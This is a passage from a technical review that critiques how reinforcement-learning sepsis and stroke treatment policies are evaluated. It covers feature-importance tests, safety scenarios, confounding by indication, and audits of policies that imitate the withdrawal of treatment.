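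Lead time needs the most care, because it is easy to inflate. Monard and colleagues' rule of counting only new alarms is a good start. Lead time should be measured up to when doctors recognised the problem, for instance when they started a vasopressor, because death may come days after staff knew it was likely. Patients who deteriorated without any alarm should be included in the average as having had no warning. The agent's alarm should also be compared with a plain threshold on SOFA, lactate or MAP, set to produce the same number of false alarms, because making any alarm go off more often also makes it go off earlier.

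## Whether treatment recommendations depend on the markers

An agent's risk estimate can follow a patient's decline closely while its recommended treatment stays the same, as with agent A and the woman with pneumonia. To test the recommendations, researchers change the patient information the agent receives and check whether it recommends a different treatment. They also write clinical rules and count how often the agent's recommendations break them.

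### Four tests of an input

| Test | What the researcher does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | Disconnects one input from the trained network | The loss of performance across all patients |
| Permutation importance | Shuffles one input's values among patients | How often the recommendations change |
| Surrogate model | Trains a second, simpler model to predict the policy's recommendations | Which inputs the second model relies on |
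| Single-input edit | Changes one value for one patient, such as MAP from 75 to 55 | Whether that patient's recommendation changes, and in which direction |

Disconnecting an input has the same effect as setting it to zero. Researchers usually rescale inputs so that zero is the average, so removing mean arterial pressure (MAP) has the same effect as entering an average MAP for every patient. Because researchers don't retrain the network afterwards, a large loss of performance means that this particular network relied on MAP, but another network might do just as well without it.

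Correlated inputs can make an important marker look unimportant. Suppose a policy decides on vasopressors from the average of k inputs that are all copies of the same blood pressure reading, with variance σ². Shuffling one copy changes that average by (x′ − x)/k, where x is the patient's own value and x′ is another patient's. The mean squared change is

2σ²/k².

With four copies of blood pressure as inputs, each copy appears to matter only a sixteenth as much as a single input would, even though blood pressure alone determines the decision. Hospital records contain near-copies of this kind, since systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, MAP and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) carry overlapping information. Shuffling all the copies together as a group gives 2σ² again.

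A surrogate model can also have the opposite error and assign importance to an input that the policy never receives. Agent C's state did not include MAP, but its recommendations changed when MAP fell because other signs changed too. A surrogate with access to MAP would probably rank MAP highly.

Shuffling also creates impossible patients. One might have a MAP of 50 and a diastolic pressure of 80, although MAP can't be lower than diastolic pressure. Another might have a SOFA total of 2 and a creatinine of 6 mg/dL, which scores 4 points by itself. The network wasn't trained on such patients, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it responds to real ones. Single-input edits have the same problem unless the researcher changes related values too, as in audits that worsen both a patient's MAP and lactate.

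With the AI Clinician, an edit can change the recommended treatment only if it moves the patient to another group. Let a be the MAP value at the centre of the patient's own group and b the value at the centre of a neighbouring group. If an edit changes the patient's MAP by δ standard deviations, the patient moves to the neighbouring group only if 2δ(b − a) exceeds the squared distance to the neighbouring centre minus the squared distance to the patient's own centre, both measured before the edit. For example, if the edit lowers MAP by 2 standard deviations and the neighbouring centre's MAP is 1.5 standard deviations lower, 2δ(b − a) is 6, so the patient doesn't move if the difference in squared distances is 10.

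Removal and permutation also don't show whether high or low values of a marker make a treatment more likely. MAP would rank at the top for a policy that gave vasopressors to patients with high blood pressure and withheld them from patients with low blood pressure, just as it would for a sensible policy.

### The ICU-Sepsis benchmark

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) combined removal and permutation with model checking, which calculates the exact probability of events in a mathematical model. The model was *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas), a public benchmark built from about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients in much the same way as the AI Clinician. It has 25 treatments and 716 states, three of which only mark how a stay ended. Each state comes with 47 measurements, averaged over the patients grouped into it. The reward is 1 for survival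 at 90 days and 0 for death, without discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate.

Gross calculated that the best possible policy in this model has a survival rate of 0.8751 and the worst 0.633. Choudhary and colleagues report 0.78 for both the doctors' policy and choosing treatments at random. They warn against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark, and the doctors' policy doing no better than random treatment is a good reason to heed that warning.

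To ask clinical questions of the model, Gross labelled states by their measurements. "High SOFA" means the top 25% of SOFA values and "low blood pressure" means the bottom 25% of mean blood pressure, so neither label corresponds to a clinical threshold such as 65 mmHg. The questions are in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. One of them is

P_min(¬high_sofa U died) = 0.0504,

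where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In words: across all possible policies, what is the lowest probability that a patient dies without ever having entered a high-SOFA state? The answer is about 5%. The equivalent figure for dying without ever entering a low-blood-pressure state is 5.3%.

The 5% is a minimum for every policy, including the one with the best survival. That policy has a mortality of 12.49%, so at least two in five of its deaths (5.04 out of 12.49) are among patients who never entered a high-SOFA state. Gross describes the 5% as holding even under the most favourable policy, but the policy that minimises this number need not be good for patients. It could lower the number by making patients sicker, so that they pass through a high-SOFA state before they die.

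If that is true of real patients, an agent should assign substantial risk to some patients with moderate SOFA scores, and a check that accepts substantial risk only at high scores would wrongly count this as an error. But the figure may overstate how common such patients are. A state's SOFA score is an average over its patients, so some patients in a state with a moderate score have high scores. The records also cover only about three days around the onset of sepsis, while deaths are counted for 90 days, so a patient's organs may have failed after the records ended.

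Gross also found that under every policy, at least 44.3% of patients enter a high-SOFA state and at least 52.7% enter a low-blood-pressure state. These figures include patients who are already in such a state when their records begin, so they don't measure how often treatment fails to prevent deterioration.

### Past fluid as a shortcut

Gross trained a neural network to copy the best policy, then trained it further. During the further training, a program called a shield replaced any choice that wasn't optimal. As expected from this training, the network reached the maximum survival of 0.8751.

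The importance tests gave much worse results. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other input. In the permutation test, past fluid was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function, and that it could fail where past doses and the patient's condition are less closely linked.

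There are good reasons for a policy to use past fluid. Doctors tend to give more fluid to patients they are worried about, so the last dose carries information about severity, perhaps including signs not recorded in the database. The guideline's next step also depends on whether the patient has already had the initial 30 mL/kg, although the total given so far would be more useful for that decision than the amount given in the last four hours. If doctors followed the agent's recommendations, the last dose would reflect the agent's choice instead of a doctor's judgment.

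The benchmark may also cause some of the dependence. It counts a treatment as available in a state only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times, and it assigns any other treatment the average effect of the available ones. If doctors usually continue roughly the same dose, the available treatments in a state with high past fluid will mostly be high doses, and even a perfect policy will appear to follow the last dose.

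A further problem is that the model checker found the best policy from the state numbers alone, without using any of the 47 measurements. The network receives the measurements instead of the state number, so it only has to identify the state to copy that policy. Past fluid may matter only because it helps tell the states apart. Another network could make the same recommendations in every state while relying mainly on lactate or creatinine. The 93.4% therefore describes how this network recognises states and doesn't establish why the recommended treatments are good.

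Retraining the network without past fluid would help show whether it needs that input. If survival returned to 0.8751, which seems likely because 46 other measurements could still distinguish the states, the input was convenient but unnecessary. Researchers would need patients from a hospital that gives fluid differently to find out whether relying on the input is dangerous.

The timing of the data is also worth checking. Gross describes the input as the dose from the previous window. In the related design by Raghu and colleagues, the state includes fluid intake totalled over four-hour windows, and the treatment is also a four-hour fluid total. If a pipeline took the input and the treatment from the same window, the input would contain the doctor's decision, and its apparent importance would result from that data error.

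The network's three most common recommendations, which cover 67.7% of states, are no treatment, the highest fluid level and the second-highest, all without a vasopressor. Since most of its decisions are about fluid, it is fairly natural for a fluid input to come first. A more direct test would measure how often the policy withholds vasopressors from patients in a low-blood-pressure state. Gross gives this as an example of a question that can be answered with the software, but doesn't report the answer.

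### Rankings from surrogate models

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described the agent's decisions as clinically interpretable. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict from patient data whether doctors gave each drug and whether the agent recommended it. They concluded from the forests' importance rankings that the agent "relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters".

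Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, called this misleading at best. They argued that the rankings for doctors and agent should be almost identical, and that any difference came from random variation in the forests. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues correctly pointed out that the two forests predict different things, because the agent often recommends a drug that the doctors didn't give. They also conceded that the rankings can't explain a decision about an individual patient.

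Jeter and colleagues also imagined a policy that copies doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many chronic illnesses. Komorowski and colleagues answered that a ranking would reveal the role of chronic illness, which is exactly what they wanted it to do. But the ranking would look much the same for a policy that gave those patients extra treatment. Someone reading it would see a sensible medical variable near the top and might well approve. (Whether explanations like this change clinicians' decisions is a separate matter.)

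Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, applied the same approach to an agent adapted from Raghu and colleagues' design. SOFA was the most important input for predicting both whether the agent recommended a vasopressor and whether doctors gave one. Shock index and mean blood pressure ranked high, while gender and readmission ranked lowest. Jia and colleagues took these rankings as confirmation that the decisions were clinically interpretable.

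The forests excluded the current vasopressor dose, but SOFA's circulation points largely reflect it, which may partly explain why SOFA ranked first.

The rankings are also unstable. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) asked whether Jia and colleagues' model suited patients with sepsis during or after pregnancy. White blood cell counts are normally higher in pregnancy, for example, so a policy that relied heavily on them might recommend the wrong treatment. The researchers built the model ten times and ranked the inputs each time. Ranks varied most among the top inputs, many of which could have swapped places from one run to the next. Gender, which ranked near the bottom in the original study, was in the top group along with SOFA.

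Carey and colleagues concluded that the method was not a useful evaluation tool in this situation. They still cite the absence of risky inputs near the top of the ranking as evidence that the model treats both groups consistently, but this is hard to justify when the ranking is so unstable. Their comparison of the recommendations themselves is better evidence, though it includes only 74 maternal patients and 370 controls.

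Their result has two possible explanations. The ten policies may have relied on different inputs, or the forests may have ranked the inputs differently even where the policies agreed. Fitting ten forests to a single policy would distinguish between these explanations. The same uncertainty affects the 93.4%, which comes from one trained network. Removal and permutation give consistent results for that network, but neither shows what a second training run would produce.

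### Safety scenarios

Jeter and colleagues also examined individual recommendations from their own version of the agent, which used one-hour steps and was built from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose MAP was below 65 for much of a 15-hour stretch. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and that the case was cherry-picked, since the patient's doctors had tolerated a MAP of 50 for more than ten hours. One patient isn't enough to settle the question. A better test is to state a rule in advance and count how often the policy breaks it.

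Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician itself in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Clinical experts defined four scenarios, each a likely overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. Two use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. The table gives the scenarios and the doctors' results, which come from 984,269 data points in MIMIC-III.

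| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe treatment | Data points that qualify | Doctors gave unsafe treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 μg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| D | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

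By these rules, doctors left more than half of the very low blood pressures almost untreated. To find out why, Festor and colleagues trained models to predict the doctors' unsafe decisions, then used SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. In scenario A, low SOFA and low lactate were associated with leaving the pressure untreated. Doctors may have accepted a low reading in patients who otherwise seemed fairly well. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, and that a few conditions justify an unusually high blood pressure.

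Doctors made an unsafe choice at 21,489 data points and the AI Clinician at 20,079, about 7% fewer. The AI Clinician did significantly better than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, with no significant difference in C. The doctors' counts for the four scenarios add up to exactly 1,000 more than the 21,489 total, so either some data points fall under two scenarios or one of the figures is wrong.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the agent made as many unsafe choices as the doctors did in scenarios B and D, 6,503 in total, and was unsafe at all 661 data points in C. That accounts for only 7,164 of its 20,079 unsafe choices. The other 12,915 must then come from scenario A, so the agent recommended almost no treatment for at least 44% of the blood pressure readings below 55. It did better than the doctors, but a policy whose treatment depended strongly on blood pressure wouldn't do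 this so often. Unrecorded reasons can excuse some of the doctors' decisions but not the agent's, because the agent has no access to them.

The way the agent groups patients may partly explain this, since a group with an unremarkable average MAP can contain some patients below 55. The four-hour steps can also hide the connection between blood pressure and treatment. Jeter and colleagues point out that a patient's MAP can crash and recover on a vasopressor within one step. The record may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor, and an agent could learn from this to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

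### Adding the rules to the reward

Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that matched an unsafe scenario. They chose 30 by trial and error. On the AI Clinician's scale, 30 points is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point increase in the risk of death.

Unsafe choices fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made but only 6% fewer than the original agent made. By the same calculation as before, the agent still ignored very low blood pressure in at least 40% of scenario A cases, despite an explicit penalty for doing so.

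Grouping patients probably dilutes the penalty. If 10% of the untreated patients in a group have a MAP below 55, the average penalty for giving no treatment in that group is only 3 points, equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of mortality. A larger penalty would change more recommendations, but it would also push the agent to treat the other 90%. A rule that checked each patient's actual MAP before a recommendation would avoid this, but passing the safety test would then be evidence about the rule rather than about what the policy had learned.

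Festor and colleagues report that the retraining improved safety without harming performance. Off-policy evaluation gave a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. These values are hard to believe. If we ignore discounting, 99.5 implies that 0.25% of patients would die under the original policy, and 0 implies that half die under their doctors. The actual figure in the AI Clinician's data was about 22%. The evaluation is too inaccurate to show whether the penalty caused any deaths. Festor and colleagues also note that part of the drop from 99.5 to 90 is automatic, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one didn't.

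### Abrupt changes in vasopressor dose

A recommendation can also change too much when a patient's condition changes. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes, so suddenly stopping a high dose can make blood pressure collapse. Suddenly starting a high dose can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Doctors normally adjust the dose in steps.

Jia and colleagues counted how many of 2,160 test patients had at least one jump between no vasopressor and the highest of the five dose levels from one four-hour step to the next. They included jumps in either direction. The median dose at the highest level is 0.786 μg/kg/min.

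| Policy | Patients with a maximum jump | Time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.6% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 7.9% | 24% | 8.07 |

The learned policy's recommendations probably jump so often because the agent treats the 25 treatments as unrelated options. If giving no vasopressor and giving the highest dose have almost equal Q values in some state, a small change in the patient's readings can switch the recommendation from one to the other, skipping the doses in between.

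These jumps are between recommendations that nobody carried out. Each patient's next state in the records resulted from the doctors' dose and might have been different after the agent's dose. A four-hour step is also long enough for a doctor to raise a dose gradually from zero to the maximum, so some of the jumps counted in the doctors' 2.6% may not have been abrupt.

Jia and colleagues made two changes to produce the modified policy. They added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the state, and they added a penalty to the training loss,

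λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0),

where λ sets the penalty's weight. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. The penalty may have done little, since it depends on which treatment has the highest Q value. That switches abruptly from one treatment to another, and ordinary neural-network training needs quantities that change smoothly.

The threshold also misses drops from the highest dose level to the lowest non-zero one. The lowest non-zero level has a median of 0.04, so such a drop is 0.746, just under 0.75. It incurs no penalty and doesn't count as a maximum jump in the table, although it would be almost as dangerous for the patient as one that does. Jia and colleagues do report that the modified policy's dose changes were smoother overall.

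Their fix gives the policy information about the previous vasopressor dose, while Gross regards heavy reliance on the previous fluid dose as a weakness. These positions are compatible because a safe policy needs the last dose to decide how much to change it, but should use the patient's condition to decide whether to raise or lower it. Editing the previous dose and the blood pressure separately could distinguish between these uses, which an importance ranking can't do.

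The policy with the most jumps has the highest estimated value in the table. Jia and colleagues calculated the values using a model fitted to the hospital records, which contain few such jumps and therefore little evidence of the harm they cause.

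## How past treatment distorts what the model learns about risk

Doctors give the strongest treatments to the patients they are most worried about, so an agent can wrongly learn that a treatment causes death (confounding by indication). It can also classify a patient as never having been in danger when treatment is keeping that patient alive. A check against clinical markers can miss both errors, because treatment changes the markers too.

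### A worked example

Take 1,000 invented patients with sepsis, some of whom receive a vasopressor:

| Group | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 | 72 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 780 | 39 (5%) |
| All | 200 | 73 (36.5%) | 800 | 51 (6.4%) |

The drug lowers mortality among severely ill patients from 60% to 40% and makes no difference to mildly ill ones. Yet overall, treated patients die almost six times as often as untreated patients, because 90% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 2.5% of untreated patients.

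On the AI Clinician's scale, an agent whose state separates the two groups values a severe patient at 20 with the drug and −20 without it, so it recommends the drug. An agent whose state mixes the groups estimates 27 with the drug and 87 without it, so it never recommends the drug, even for severe patients.

The standard correction, called adjustment, compares treated and untreated patients within each group and then weights the groups by size. If everyone got the drug, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12% would die, compared with 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16% if nobody did.

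Adjusting for severity works only if the records contain it and the agent's state preserves it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and trained a sepsis policy on the groups. They repeated this four times with different random starting points for the grouping, and the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. This is probably partly because each grouping mixes sicker and healthier patients differently, and so leaves different confounding.

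### Blood pressure and SOFA after treatment

Now suppose that all 200 severe patients start with a low MAP, and that the drug restores it to normal in 120 of the 180 who receive it. For simplicity, let these 120 die at the same 40% rate as the other 60. If the record shows only the pressure after treatment, it looks like this:

| MAP in the record | On a vasopressor | Not on a vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
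| Normal | 140 patients, 49 deaths (35%) | 780 patients, 39 deaths (5%) |
| Low | 60 patients, 24 deaths (40%) | 20 patients, 12 deaths (60%) |

An agent that receives MAP but not the vasopressor dose estimates a risk of about 10% for all 920 patients with a normal reading, although the 120 whose pressure is normal only because of the drug have a risk of 40%. Among these 920 patients, the vasopressor also appears to multiply the risk of death by seven. The agent therefore recommends no vasopressor for any of the 920, including the 120 who depend on it. Its recommendation for patients with a low MAP is correct, so a test that lowered a patient's MAP and checked whether the agent recommended a vasopressor would miss the error.

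Jeter and colleagues described how this can happen within a single four-hour step. Shorter steps would only partly solve this, because a patient can stay on a vasopressor for days with a normal MAP at every step.

Adding the current dose to the state improves the risk estimate, which rises from 10% to 35% for patients on the drug with a normal MAP. But the agent still has to decide whether to continue the drug, and the data on that decision are confounded too. Doctors usually stop a vasopressor because the patient is recovering, which makes stopping look beneficial, but they sometimes stop it because the patient is dying, which makes stopping look lethal.

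Matching patients on SOFA can bias a comparison of treated and untreated patients in favour of norepinephrine, because SOFA gives more circulation points for higher doses. For example, two patients could each have a total of 8 on the original score. One is on a high dose and gets 4 points for circulation, so the other organs account for 4. The other has a low MAP, is not on the drug, and gets 1 point for circulation, so the other organs account for 7. Matching them would therefore compare a treated patient with an untreated one whose other organs are in worse condition.

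One remedy is to adjust only for measurements from before the treatment began. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* is a study of patients with cirrhosis who were already on norepinephrine. The researchers originally adjusted for readings from the first six hours, some of which the treatment might have changed. They then refitted their model using only readings from the start of that window and got similar estimates. This makes it less likely that the choice of readings produced the result, although they acknowledge that confounding may remain.

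### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one system, which learned simple rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia.

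The rule's forecasts were correct under usual care, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would remove the care that made them correct. The value of a state under the doctors' policy is ambiguous in the same way. A high value can mean that the patient is safe, or safe only while the doctors continue their current care.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but they could find the weight responsible and change it. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural network too, but worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women.

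Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 patients to fit a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each measurement, plus a few for pairs of measurements. In this model, asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with those last two conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest investigating further and, if this is confirmed, deleting or redrawing the curves for those two conditions. Retraining without the asthma input might not be enough, because other inputs, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information.

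The asthma rule stood out because it contradicts medical knowledge, but confounding is much harder to notice when the learned pattern agrees with it. For example, an agent that assigns a high risk to patients on large vasopressor doses looks sensible whether it has learned that these patients are very ill or that the drug kills them.

### Less treatment for the sickest patients

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records therefore contained little or no evidence about what happens to these patients without treatment, so the agent's estimates of that outcome were guesses.

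In the worked example, treated severe patients have a value of 20. If the 20 untreated severe patients were missing from the records, a neural network would have to estimate the value of leaving severe patients untreated partly from untreated mild patients, who have a value of 90. Any estimate above 20 would lead it to recommend no drug for severe patients.

Raghu and colleagues found that their policy departed from the doctors' when SOFA was above 15. They attributed this to a lack of data and advised against relying on the policy for such patients. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) put more weight on the reward, arguing that it penalised high SOFA scores, so the agent received poor returns whenever doctors treated severe sepsis aggressively. They credit this explanation to Gottesman and colleagues, but that group's agent had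 no SOFA penalty because it received no reward until the end of a stay. The SOFA penalty in Raghu and colleagues' reward was also tiny compared with the one for death. The lack of untreated severe patients is a better explanation because it fits both agents.

Researchers can limit this kind of guesswork by restricting the agent to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, as in the AI Clinician, or by using conservative Q-learning. Neither method removes confounding. In the worked example, the agent that mixed severe and mild patients got the wrong answer even though it had 200 treated and 800 untreated patients to learn from.

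### The dispute over the no-drug policy

The original AI Clinician study included a comparison with a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the way the study scored policies.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's score is not comparable with those of the other policies. Importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug, so the score reflects only the healthiest patients. Gottesman and colleagues, whose co-authors included Komorowski, had already found the same effect in their own data and called it selection bias.

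Importance sampling can avoid this bias if it accounts for severity and has enough patients. In the worked example, a severe patient has a 10% chance of going untreated, so each of the 20 untreated severe patients gets a weight of 10, and together they represent all 200. Their 12 deaths count as 120, and the untreated mild patients contribute another 40, so the estimate is 160 deaths per 1,000, the correct 16%. But the estimate depends on those 20 patients, and in real records, with a treatment decision every four hours for several days, there may be no severely ill patient who went untreated throughout.

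Komorowski and colleagues deny that the AI Clinician's score has this problem. They argue that if the bias were important, the agent would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This doesn't follow, because the agent learned its recommendations from a model of how patients move between states, and the team used importance sampling only afterwards, to score the finished policies. According to Riachi and colleagues, the team used those scores to choose among 500 candidates, but that would favour no treatment only if some candidates recommended it. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still get its score from a few patients with short, uncomplicated stays.

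Komorowski and colleagues also note that the doctors' policy scores lowest, even though it is closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician is. But the doctors' policy matches the recorded treatments, so importance sampling scores it on all patients, including the sickest.

Gottesman and colleagues measured how few patients a policy's score can depend on. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments a learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

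Jeter and colleagues restricted their own version to patients who had received both treatments, so that everyone in it had needed care. Their critics objected that this removes one of the hardest decisions in sepsis care, when to start treatment. The restriction also leaves some confounding, since sicker patients still receive higher doses. The problem arises outside importance sampling too, since Liu and colleagues' policy of giving almost no treatment also did well when they scored it with Q values.

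### Policies that copy the withdrawal of treatment

Doctors also stop treatment when they and a dying patient's family have agreed on comfort care. The vasopressor dose then falls while lactate rises and blood pressure drops, the opposite of what the guidelines recommend for a patient doctors are trying to save. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, cite a review in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. Ren and Liao's own data had no labels to separate these decisions from ordinary dose reductions.

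The effect on an agent depends on how it learns. If it learns from outcomes, it may overestimate the danger of reducing a dose, because death tends to follow when doctors stop the drug. If it learns by copying doctors, it may reduce the dose just as a patient gets worse. Ren and Liao call this copying "toxic mimicry" and built an audit to detect it.

The audit covered two models trained on MIMIC-III. Both choose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose based on the last six four-hour steps. MedDT learns to reproduce the doctors' doses, and its inputs include the earlier doses and the future reward. HCT-RL doesn't receive the earlier doses. It combines copying the doctors' doses with an estimate of each treatment's value, trained with conservative Q-learning.

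The audits change a patient's recorded measurements and compare the models' recommendations before and after:

| Audit | Change to the record | Response that passes | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant noise | Random changes to creatinine at every step | Almost no change in dose | Average change of 0.060 | Average change of 0.032 |
| Rising lactate | Lactate fixed at one level for all six steps, from 2 standard deviations below average to 5 above | More treatment at higher levels | About 15% less at moderate to high levels, then a partial recovery | About 10% more |
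| Falling pressure | MAP lowered from 1 standard deviation above average to 2 below, first alone, then with rising heart rate and lactate | A steeper rise in vasopressor when all three worsen | Nearly the same rise | A steeper rise |

Ren and Liao then repeated the noise and blood pressure audits on MIMIC-IV without retraining. MedDT did worse there on the blood pressure audit, recommending less vasopressor when all three measurements deteriorated than when only MAP did. HCT-RL still passed. (Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so this is a limited test of whether the results generalise.)

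MedDT scored better on the standard metrics. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its doses and the doctors', was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL. This metric penalises a model for not copying a withdrawal. Suppose 2% of the recorded decisions were withdrawals and a safer model kept the dose 0.7 units higher each time. Its error would rise by 0.02 × 0.7² = 0.0098, as much as MedDT's entire error. MedDT can also get a low error by repeating the previous dose, since doses often stay the same from one step to the next.

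The other metric was fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate network on the records to estimate a policy's value. MedDT scored 65.3 and HCT-RL 63.4, each with an uncertainty of about one point. Ren and Liao describe this metric as another measure of imitation, but it uses outcomes. It probably failed to detect the problem because it averages over all patients, few of whom are having treatment withdrawn at any given step. It also uses no more information than the agents do about why a dose fell.

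MedDT's response to lactate is a good reason not to use MedDT, but the evidence for what causes that response is weaker. The lactate audit measured fluid and vasopressor together, so it doesn't directly support the abstract's claim that MedDT reduces the vasopressor dose as lactate rises. MedDT also received the patient's real earlier doses alongside the edited lactate. The edited record may therefore describe a patient who had extreme lactate for a whole day while doctors barely reacted, which is unlike most patients in the training data. HCT-RL never receives a history with this mismatch between lactate and treatment.

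The two passing results also need some caution. HCT-RL's response to lactate had a perfect rank correlation, but this means only that the dose never fell as lactate rose. The dose increased by only 10% across seven standard deviations of lactate, which is a very weak response to a marker of shock. Creatinine measures kidney function, which doctors consider when they give fluid, so it isn't clear that a policy should ignore it.

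Ren and Liao attribute HCT-RL's better results partly to weights that reduce the influence of common but misleading actions, such as withdrawing treatment. Each weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability of the recorded dose in that state. If most doctors continue treatment at high lactate, withdrawals are rare there, so the weights increase their influence. The better results may come more from how HCT-RL is trained to copy doctors. In that training, errors on doses above 0.01 count about 21 times as heavily as errors on doses at or near zero, so the steps at which doctors gave nothing have little influence.

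A direct test would be to remove patients in comfort care, retrain MedDT and check whether its response to lactate becomes normal. Ren and Liao say their data preparation follows the AI Clinician's, which excluded patients who died soon after their vasopressor was stopped. If they kept that exclusion, many of the clearest cases of treatment withdrawal were missing from the training data. The lactate and blood pressure results also come from one training run of each model.

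### Apparent gains in a stroke registry

Confounding can also make a learned policy look better than the doctors. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied this in 44,894 patients admitted after a 2018 guideline change, drawn from a Korean stroke registry of 129,033. The agent chose among six options for preventing clots, some including a statin, in the acute phase and again at discharge. Its reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

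Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate how much better the learned policy was than the doctors'. The estimate depended heavily on whether the reward still contained the patient's prognosis at admission:

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
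| Disability and early worsening, both minus prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

To remove the effect of prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability at three months from 743 items known at admission, excluding treatments. The model explained 70% of the variation. The new reward was the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, so the agent was no longer rewarded for a patient who was always likely to do well.

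In the worked example, 42% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones die under usual care. If the state omits severity, mortality appears 30 percentage points higher among treated patients than untreated ones. The treated group had 73 deaths against 76.6 expected, and the untreated group had 51 against 47.4. After subtracting the expected deaths, treatment appears to lower mortality by 2.25 points, which is at least the right direction.

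If the state includes severity, the subtraction makes no difference. Subtracting 42 points from both 40% and 60% leaves the same 20-point gap. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition at admission, which no policy can change, so it should cancel out when we compare two policies. If removing the prognosis does change the result, the evaluation probably had not fully adjusted for severity, although Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" and treats it as separate from the usual kind. The agent's state had only 421 features, so it lacked some of the information behind the predictions, and its networks may have used the rest imperfectly.

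The one-year results are the most convincing because the original and adjusted rewards differ only in the subtraction, and the gain still disappeared with the adjusted reward. At three months, the original reward also included terms for death and near-complete recovery, which the adjusted version dropped, so part of that change may be unrelated to prognosis.

Rhee also adjusted the two parts of the three-month reward separately:

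| | Early worsening unadjusted | Early worsening adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Disability unadjusted | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Disability adjusted | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

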